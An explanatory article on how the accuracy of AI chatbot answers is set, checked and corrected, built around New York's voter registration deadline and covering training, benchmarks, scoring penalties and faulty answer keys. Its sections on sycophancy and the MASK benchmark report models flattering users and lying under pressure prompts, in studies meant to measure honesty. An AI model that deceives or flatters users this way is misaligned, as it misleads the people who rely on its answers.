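# How the factual accuracy of AI chatbot answers is set, checked and corrected

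## How a chatbot produces an answer and who can change it

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work similarly. Each runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. A language model on its own has no table of facts to draw on. Whether the chatbot's answer is true depends on the text the developer trained the model on, the people who rated its practice answers, the standing instructions it runs under, and the web pages the program fetches. After release, it also depends on outsiders, who test the product, complain about it and sometimes sue.

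Many people now rely on chatbot answers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, put weekly users across the company's products at 1.2 billion. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they search for information with them. Millions of people ask chatbots when and where to vote and how to register, according to States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026).

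One such question is what the deadline is for registering to vote in New York. For the general election of 3 November 2026, Oneida County's *Election Calendar* gives 24 October, ten days before the election. Until the end of 2022 the deadline was 25 days before an election. John Jay College's *New York State Voting Legislation*, a digest of changes in the state's election law, dates the change to 1 January 2023. Under the old rule, the 2026 deadline would be 9 October. If a chatbot gives that date to someone who asks on 12 October, it wrongly implies that the deadline has passed, when the person still has twelve days to register.

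A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* applies the word to any response that is not factually accurate, from a wrong date to a made-up citation. Some researchers use it only for statements with no basis in the training text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a common alternative. Under that narrower definition, "9 October" would not be a hallucination, because many old pages support it. The broad definition is more useful to a voter, who loses the vote whether or not the wrong date came from the training text.

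### Prediction learned from text

Developers begin with *pre-training*. They run enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure under state law, reports that the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens.

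The developer chooses the training text, but other people influence what is available. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and whatever users, trainers and researchers supply. Publishers can withhold their work. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* states that the company leaves out sources it knows to have paywalls and sources that have opted out. Volunteers write much of the public internet, including encyclopedia articles and forum posts, without any thought of training a chatbot.

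Both New York rules are in that text. The 25-day rule was published long before the other, and the page that states it has no note that a later law replaced it. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) point out in *Truth Machines* that a model is more likely to repeat a claim the more often it appears in the training text. In their example, a machine trained only on European writing from before 1500 would keep putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Pre-training also stops at some date, called the *knowledge cutoff*, so the model contains nothing about changes made to a law after that date.

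*PhantomBench* (2026), a paper on how models respond to concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate something about it. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof that this should happen even if everything in the training text were true.

The proof starts by using the model as a sorter. Someone shows it a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The theorem then ties writing to sorting:

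share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pre-training keeps δ low. If the model has no information about the birthdays, the sorter does no better than chance and gets about half the statements wrong. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of about one, so nearly every birthday the model writes will be false.

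From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern: it should be at least the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies to a model that has only been pre-trained, before it is taught to decline questions it can't answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates.

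New York's registration deadline is hardly that obscure, because many pages repeat it. But the last day to register for a village election might well appear on only one page, and the birthday argument applies to facts like that.

### Ratings and rules

A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, which may not produce an answer. Given the New York question, it might write another question, as if continuing a list of frequently asked questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot in *post-training*.

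A large part of this is *human feedback training*, which trains a model towards answers that people rated more highly. Its technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* lists two kinds of human input, demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person writes the kind of answer the developer wants. In a comparison, a person looks at several answers to one question and picks the best. Developers can't pay people to judge every practice answer, so they use the ratings to build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. During training, the chatbot generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

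Paid raters do most of the comparing. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, Munn and colleagues describe about 40 English-speaking workers whom OpenAI told to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and who often disagreed with each other. Practice has changed since, but the basic difficulty remains. A rater might have a few minutes to compare two answers, one that simply gives 24 October and another that gives 9 October, explains the 25-day rule clearly and says where to find the form. A rater who lives in New York might spot the error, but one who lives elsewhere and has no time to check may well prefer the second answer, and the reward model is then trained on a preference for the wrong date. Ratings can also lead to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, for example by answering yes to "it's 25 days, right?"

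Test scoring can also discourage *abstention*, a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who train a model to score highly on such tests therefore train it to guess.

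Developers also write rules and train their models to follow them. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which outlines how its models should behave. A rule might require a model to admit doubt, or to prefer official sources on elections. Users have a smaller role. In *Our approach*, Google asks people to rate individual Gemini responses, and OpenAI says the feedback it trains on includes feedback from users whose settings allow it.

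### From question to reply

The model's training is over before anyone types the New York question. The program then assembles one long text for the model to continue. This text usually begins with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Users normally do not see these instructions, which may set the tone, list the available tools and give today's date. Without the date, the model has little basis for deciding whether "the deadline" means 2024 or 2026. A company that builds its own assistant on someone else's model adds its own instructions. An instruction to answer in one sentence could make the model leave out a condition that applies only to mailed forms. An instruction to distrust a certain kind of news outlet would bias its answers on every subject that outlet covers.

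The user's wording also affects the answer. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia Secretary of State Kris Warner gave the example of a Harrison County resident who asks for local voting details without naming the state. Seven other states also have a Harrison County, so the chatbot may give accurate details for the wrong one, such as Harrison County, Texas.

Most large chatbots can also use *retrieval*, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to use while it answers. The model generates a search query, a search engine returns a list of results, and the program opens some of the pages and adds passages from them to the text the model is working from. Retrieval is the best remedy for a knowledge cutoff, and it gives whoever maintains the pages a good deal of influence over the answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate,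 Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) lists local newspapers, national news and reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia among the sources that chatbots cite on American elections.

A chatbot can fetch a real page from a reputable source and still find outdated information. CBS News' *New York voter registration deadlines to know for the 2024 election* (2024) correctly gives that year's deadline as 26 October, but the 2026 deadline is 24 October. Fair Elections Center's *New York State Voting Guide* states the ten-day rule correctly but lists dates for 2025, which are a day off for 2026. A model can get the 2026 deadline right by counting back ten days from 3 November instead of copying a listed date. Sometimes a chatbot can't read the best page at all. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may fail to read a site because of a paywall or a robots.txt file, in which the site's owner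 lists what automated visitors should not access. The program then has to rely on other sources. Links under an answer offer some protection if the user opens them, though the linked page does not always contain the claim.

Finally, the model produces the reply one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, usually with a little randomness, and adds it to the text before the next round. Two people who ask the same thing a minute apart can therefore get different dates. An early error also tends to persist. After "the deadline is October 9", the probable continuation is a sentence about the 25-day rule, so the reply goes on to give a reason for the wrong date. Many current models generate working notes before the visible reply, which gives them a chance to drop such an error but doesn't guarantee that they will. The tone of the reply does little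 to help the reader spot a mistake, because a wrong date can be stated as confidently as a right one.

### Setting, checking and correcting

People who try to make chatbots more accurate are doing one of three jobs, and it is easy to confuse them.

*Setting* is deciding what counts as correct. In New York the legislature did this when it changed the law, but anyone testing a chatbot still has to turn the law into a line in an *answer key*, the list of answers that a test counts as correct. Even here that isn't entirely straightforward, because published accounts of the deadline differ. Warren County's *2026 Election Deadlines* requires a registration form to reach the county board by 24 October. In John Jay College's summary, a mailed form also needs a postmark at least 15 days before the election, which would be 19 October. The federal Election Assistance Commission's *New York Voter Info*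 (2025) mentions 15 days only for changes of address. A form mailed on 21 October and received on 23 October is therefore on time under one reading and late under another. Whoever writes the key has to choose a reading or ask the board.

Registration deadlines in other states are harder to get right. The Election Assistance Commission's *Michigan Voter Info* (2025) lists two for Michigan, 15 days before the election by mail or online and 8 p.m. on Election Day in person. North Dakota is the only state that does not require voters to register, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter registration deadlines, 2026*, so a chatbot that gives any deadline there is wrong.

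*Checking* means comparing answers with the key or with evidence, and the person or model that does it is a *grader*. Developers grade their own models, and so do outside auditors. For the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which Gardner founded, commissioned a project that took voters' questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them, word for word, to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By late October the project had gathered more than 150,000 answers.

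*Correcting* means changing something so that the next person gets a better answer. Publishers can quickly correct the information behind answers that rely on retrieval. Once a county fixes its online calendar, the new date is available to the next program that opens the page. This doesn't change what a model learned in training. To correct errors from training, the developer has to retrain the model or edit the system prompt. Users can report a bad reply, but it may not be corrected. Regulators can require disclosure, as California does for training data. Courts can decide whether a company must pay for a false statement, which gives the company a reason to correct the next one.

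Most of these people do more than one job. A paid rater who prefers one answer to another is setting and checking accuracy at the same time, often without an answer key. Wikipedia's volunteers set, check and correct the accuracy of their own pages, but they have no control over how a chatbot uses those pages. The order of the jobs also matters. A grader whose answer key still has the 25-day rule will mark 24 October as an error, and a developer who corrects the model based on that grade will make it worse.

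## Accuracy, honesty, calibration and support by sources

People who ask whether a chatbot is truthful may mean one of four things. *Accuracy* is how closely an answer matches the facts. *Honesty* is how closely a model's statements match what it believes, to the extent that it believes anything. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Support* is whether a cited source states the claim, even if the source is wrong. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

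### Cases that pull the four apart

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the relations between statements, beliefs and facts into logical form. For every statement S, a system is

- truthful if stating S implies that S is true
- honest if stating S implies believing S
- undeluded if believing S implies that S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and its beliefs are true. An honest system can still be wrong if its beliefs are false. For example, a model that learned New York's old 25-day voter registration rule but not its replacement will give 9 October as the 2026 deadline, however the user words the question. Making this model more honest wouldn't help the voter, because the model already states what it believes.

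If a user writes "it's 24 October, right?", the same model agrees, because its training pushed it towards agreeing with people. The date is correct and the voter registers in time, but the answer is dishonest by the definition above, since the model gives 9 October whenever nobody suggests a date. Another user who suggests 30 October gets the same agreement and misses the deadline. The model would still pass an accuracy test that included only the first user's question.

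Evans and colleagues preferred standards for truthfulness to standards for honesty, partly because it is hard to inspect what a model believes. They also noted that an honesty rule could backfire, because a model rewarded for both honesty and a particular false statement can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. In another of their examples, a company spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, so the company misleads the public even though she hasn't lied. A chatbot assembled from several models and a search engine could mislead people in the same way.

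Truthfulness poses its own difficulty because nobody knows all the facts, so Evans and colleagues aimed their standard at "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. In 2026, an answer of 9 October looks negligent if it comes from a chatbot with web search, but probably not if it comes from a model with no search and a 2022 knowledge cutoff.

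*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Its standard is literal truth about the real world, so a claim that is true only within astrology, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", counts as false. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions counts as perfectly truthful.

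Lin and colleagues pointed this out themselves and added a second measure, informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. The human participant scored 94% and 87%. In that generation, the largest models tended to be the least truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Still larger models later reversed this trend, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), and by 2025 most leading models scored high on tests of this kind.

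Whether a source supports a claim is also separate from whether the claim is true. If a chatbot fetches an old page with the 25-day rule, works out 9 October from it and links to the page, the source fully supports a false claim. If it gives the correct date, 24 October, but links to a county home page with no date on it, the claim has no support. Checking support is easier than checking accuracy because it takes only the cited page and no knowledge of election law, but not every grader does it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that ranks AI models, describes a test in which models write business documents from a set of files. The grading model isn't given the files that a document cites. Its instructions are to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a well-formed reference to something the file doesn't contain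 could pass.

Unlike the other three, calibration can't be judged from a single answer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with an old example from statistics, a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a chatbot could be calibrated about birthdays, but not useful, by giving any date with a confidence of 1 in 365. Calibration becomes useful when the confidence varies between answers, because the user then knows which ones to check.

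### Measuring honesty by itself

Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present accuracy scores as evidence of honesty. Their test, MASK, separates the two by counting an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it consistently when it has no reason to lie. Each of the test's 1,500 examples contains a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, the correct answer, and a "pressure prompt", which is a realistic request (for a press statement, say) in which the truth is inconvenient.

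The software asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral words, and adds two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the software records "no belief". It measures honesty by comparing what the model wrote under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the answer key. A second language model extracts what each reply asserts. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automated verdict agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

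Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are out of date, but the trends across models may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mostly to developers' design decisions.

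MASK's lie rates combine two kinds of deception. Some pressure prompts lead the model to deceive its own user, while others ask it to write something for the user that would deceive someone else. The second kind is also bad, but it is less of a concern for a person asking for a registration deadline. MASK leaves out deception by omission. Its headline honesty score is one minus the lie rate, and an evasive reply does not count as a lie, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. Ren and colleagues report evasions separately, and no model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

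### Why models guess

MASK sets aside the questions on which a model has no settled belief. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about what happens when a model has nothing to go on and answers anyway. Their proof that writing valid statements is harder than sorting them is one step in it. The whole argument runs like this:

1. Pre-training fits a model's probabilities to the training text, which leaves them calibrated, at least in a weak sense. If scaling the model's favoured statements up or down would improve the fit, training would normally have made that change already.
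2. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern.
3. The training text lacks many of these facts altogether, and the facts that appear exactly once show roughly how many. This is a method of Alan Turing's: the share of a sample made up of things seen only once estimates the chance that the next thing will be new.
4. When a question concerns one of the missing facts, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Hence the minimum hallucination rate for a model that has only been pre-trained.
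5. Post-training could replace these errors with abstentions. But developers choose among models and training methods largely by their scores on popular tests, and most of those tests mark answers simply right or wrong.
6. Such marking favours guessing over abstention, however unsure the model is, so the highest scorer tends to be a model that guesses.

The mathematics covers the first four steps. For the fifth, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the argument, adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because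 it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. This is good evidence of a bad incentive, but it doesn't show that any developer actually turned down such a fix for this reason, and the fifth step remains the least secure part of the argument.

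Chatbots also make errors that don't involve rare facts. In each of ten trials in 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one, probably because it handles text as tokens rather than letters. Web search would not have fixed this, but a related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of existing tests than add another test for hallucination. Under their rule a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model ought to abstain. For t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, a slip.)

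Suppose a model gives its answer a 60% probability of being correct. Under ordinary grading, guessing earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 points, which is better than the 0 points for abstaining. Under the rule with t = 0.75, guessing earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. At a probability of 75%, the two choices earn the same on average. Raising t to 0.9 increases the penalty for an error to 9 points, and setting t to 0 restores ordinary grading.

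Indian entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, and so did the American SAT in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric", because the right level of caution depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the load limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. If a test penalises errors without stating the penalty, the model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and no single model will be best for every size of penalty. With the scoring in the question, a good model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is large. When the researchers tested with open rubrics, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy as well.

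Withholding uncertain answers also means losing correct ones. On a hundred such questions with t = 0.75, the 60%-sure model withholds 60 right answers to prevent 40 wrong ones. That makes sense for a voter asking whether it is too late to register, because the county board can give a definite answer, but it is absurd for someone trying to remember the name of a film. A developer might also reasonably fear that people will leave a chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know" for one that doesn't.

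The rule also assumes that a model can distinguish 60% confidence from 90%. A 3-point penalty has no effect on a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer. Earlier research gives the assumption some support, because it found signals inside models that predict whether an answer is right. But post-training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 showed good calibration after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

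The three outcomes (right, wrong, abstained) also describe chatbot answers only crudely. The rule has no category for a reply such as "24 October, but ask the board about the postmark if you're mailing the form", which is better than either a bare date or a refusal. It would count a biography with thirty claims and one mistake as an error. Kalai and colleagues accept both points, but defend the scheme as an improvement on tests that allow only right and wrong.

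*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection, that no change in scoring or training can remove hallucination. Its proof lists all models and all possible questions, and pairs each model with a different question. It then defines the "true" answer to each question as something other than what the paired model replies, so every model is wrong at least once.

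The construction is sound, but it defines the correct answers by reference to the models' replies, whereas real facts, such as New York's deadlines, don't depend on what models say. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the defined answer is something else. Kalai and colleagues answer claims that hallucination is inevitable with a trivial counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it has only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers by declining some questions, so the two results are compatible.

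### AA-Omniscience

The best-known attempt to penalize wrong answers in practice is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), designed at Artificial Analysis. It asks models short factual questions, without web search, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. They don't state the size of the penalty, so this is not quite an open rubric.

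A grading model marks each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *net score* is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. This amounts to a penalty of one point, or t = 0.5. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Here is how three imaginary models would do on 100 questions, with Kalai and colleagues' 3-point penalty added for comparison:

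| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | "Hallucination rate" | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses often | 70 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 67% | 10 |
| Abstains often | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 10% | 35 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. The model that guesses often has a rate of 67%, but only 22% of its answers were wrong (20 of 90). The 67% is the share of wrong answers among the 30 questions it failed to get right, or 20/(20 + 10), where the 10 are questions it did not answer.

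Which of the first two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The model that often guesses gets 20 more questions right and 15 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point, that model scores higher only when a wrong answer loses less than 1⅓ points. The silent model shows why the rate alone is not enough to compare models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that never answered would have ranked fourth of 36 on net score in November 2025, because only three models scored above zero.

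Scores have risen a great deal since. Claude 4.1 Opus led then, with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The two versions are not directly comparable, because the new one has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and drops many that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower on it than on the old one, so the real improvement is probably larger than these figures show.

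Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning that it nearly always declined to answer when it did not have the right answer. Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, but its published figures imply that it answered about 12 in every 100 wrongly, out of 21 that it did not get right, for a rate of somewhat over half. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable's score would fall to about 43, and Carbon would beat that if it got just half the questions right.

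LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. In an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis's table, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Models of that size can't hold many facts, so they presumably get these rates by declining to answer most questions.

Kalai and colleagues asked for mainstream rankings to penalize wrong answers, and this has only partly happened. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index, which developers and journalists use to compare new models. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index: 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. This formula penalizes wrong answers somewhat. Of the 15 points available, the hypothetical model that often guesses would get 8.7, the one that often abstains would get 9.5, and the one that never answers would get 5.

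However, the balance has shifted towards accuracy. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4 of the index gave the two parts 6.25% each. Version 5.0, which Raschka (2026) added to a public gallery of models on 1 November, introduced the present weights.

Most of the other 85% gives no advantage to a model that reports it can't do a task. Artificial Analysis marks the two Terminal-Bench tests, in which models carry out computer work, as pass or fail. In the main coding test, a failed check reduces the attempt's score to zero. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, includes a request for the model's confidence in each answer, but only the answer's correctness affects the index.

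## How correct answers are fixed in tests, and what the tests find

A net score like AA-Omniscience's is only as accurate as its answer key. People write answer keys and get some of the answers wrong, and a model that answers those questions correctly loses points.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on five of them. A model that knows half the facts loses two or three points, which barely affects its result. A model that knows every fact scores 95, and all five of its apparent errors come from the key. A 3-point penalty for wrong answers makes this worse, because each error in the key then turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3, and the perfect model scores 95 − 15 = 80.

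### Writing the key

Human raters wrote the questions and answers for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Each question came with at least two web links, supplied by different raters, so the "correct" answer was roughly what two people had found online. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reviewed the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) and suspected that the raters had poor incentives. They found that 119 of the questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, presumably because such questions are easy to write in bulk. One of the reference links led to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible.

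Other test makers start from a database. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) takes its facts from Wikidata, a structured companion to Wikipedia. Two annotators independently check whether each fact is true and whether the list of acceptable answers is complete. If they disagree, they show each other their evidence. If they still can't agree, a third, senior annotator decides.

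The specialist who writes a hard question usually also supplies the correct answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of expert mathematics questions, required contributors to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake and changed the answer. The contributors then read each other's questions, a language model reviewed everything, and each question that no model had solved was rechecked by its author.

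For *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models on misleading passages, pairs of annotators reviewed 150 items, and both annotators passed 149 of them. They checked only whether the passages followed the intended design and assumed that the underlying facts were right, so the 99% pass rate is not evidence that the answers are true.

Auditors of election information have to write their own answer keys. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covered 150 ordinary voting questions, 15 in each of ten states. The researchers wrote the answers before grading anything, using official state and local election websites, and also looked at news of lawsuits and new laws. Each answer listed everything they thought a voter would need, including deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the rules.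 Such a thorough key makes the grading strict, because a chatbot can give the right date and still leave out other details in the key.

### How many keys are faulty

Haas and colleagues first cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and dropping questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. They then used several web-connected models and the original links to look for conflicting evidence. They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and another 44 whose sources gave numerical answers that differed by more than 5%. These 145 questions were 12% of the 1,218. The share with some fault was higher, because they also corrected some answers and kept those questions.

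For the numerical questions they kept, Haas and colleagues replaced single values with ranges. The key for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738, and the grader now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. These repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted, from 54.0 to 58.4, though the model had not changed. They then removed questions that all the leading models got right, which lowered the score to 55.6.

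The problem is worse in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to the reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, each question should take about three to five minutes to review, and reviewers do not have to check an answer that would take more than five minutes to work out.

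*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models and a final decision by the team's own experts. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but they weren't all faulty. Some repairs changed only the explanation behind an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine.

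A better estimate, based on the scores, is that roughly a quarter of the exam's questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions and by 10 points on the whole exam. Scores on unchanged questions should stay about the same, so the changed ones must make up about 10/38 of the total. The other models' results give similar fractions. Zhai and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which FutureHouse, a research lab, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

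One repaired question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that a target model accepts or rejects. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that gave the theoretical answer was marked wrong.

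Errors like this also distort measurements of calibration. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on the exam's own scale. Much of its apparent overconfidence had been justified confidence in answers that were marked wrong in the original answer key.

So many keys are faulty partly because of how developers build hard tests. The exam's organisers discarded exact-answer questions that a model got right. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions had wrong keys and models could correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the organisers would discard those 760 and keep 190 sound questions. They would also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model's correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. This filtering alone would raise the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that models had failed, so their 12% is probably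 higher than the rate in SimpleQA as a whole.

The same effect can be used to find errors with little work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school exam and none in two other exams. This method can't find a mistake that the models share with the key, such as a popular misconception. Similarly, when models are used to repair keys, the new answers may lean towards whatever models tend to agree on. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, and one of them was in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, but it gained about as much from the repairs as its rivals did.

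### Answers that depend on time, place or opinion

Some answer keys are correct when written but become wrong later. Arizona election officials who can't match the signature on a mailed ballot give the voter a few days to confirm it. An older rule allowed five business days after any election that included a federal office. For the 2026 election the limit is five calendar days, which moves the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. Every model that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, except Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the old limit. But the new rule covers only the election cycles from 2024 to 2026. Unless the legislature extends it, the old limit will be correct again in 2028, and a grader still using the 2026 key will mark it wrong.

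Court rulings can also change the correct answer. All six models gave the answer, in English or Spanish, that Pennsylvania could reject a mailed ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A 2025 court ruling had ended that practice. Anyone who reuses an answer key like this has to recheck each answer and record the date of the check.

The correct answer may also depend on where the user lives. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on subjects where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots presented one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. Test makers can avoid this problem by naming the place in the question, as ISD did with its ten states. This makes the grading fairer, but the question becomes easier than the one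 many people would type.

On contested subjects, whoever writes the answer key has to decide what counts as a good answer. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five leading questions per state, based on false or misleading claims about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voters. They graded each reply by whether it refuted the claim, took no clear position or affirmed it. The models refuted the claims in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed them in 1% and 2%, respectively.

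The chatbots did worse on vaguer worries. Only Grok refuted the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The researchers suggest that vaguer claims are harder for journalists to debunk, which leaves models with less to draw on. A mixed reply to a vague worry may also sometimes be the accurate one, but this grading scheme gives no credit for it.

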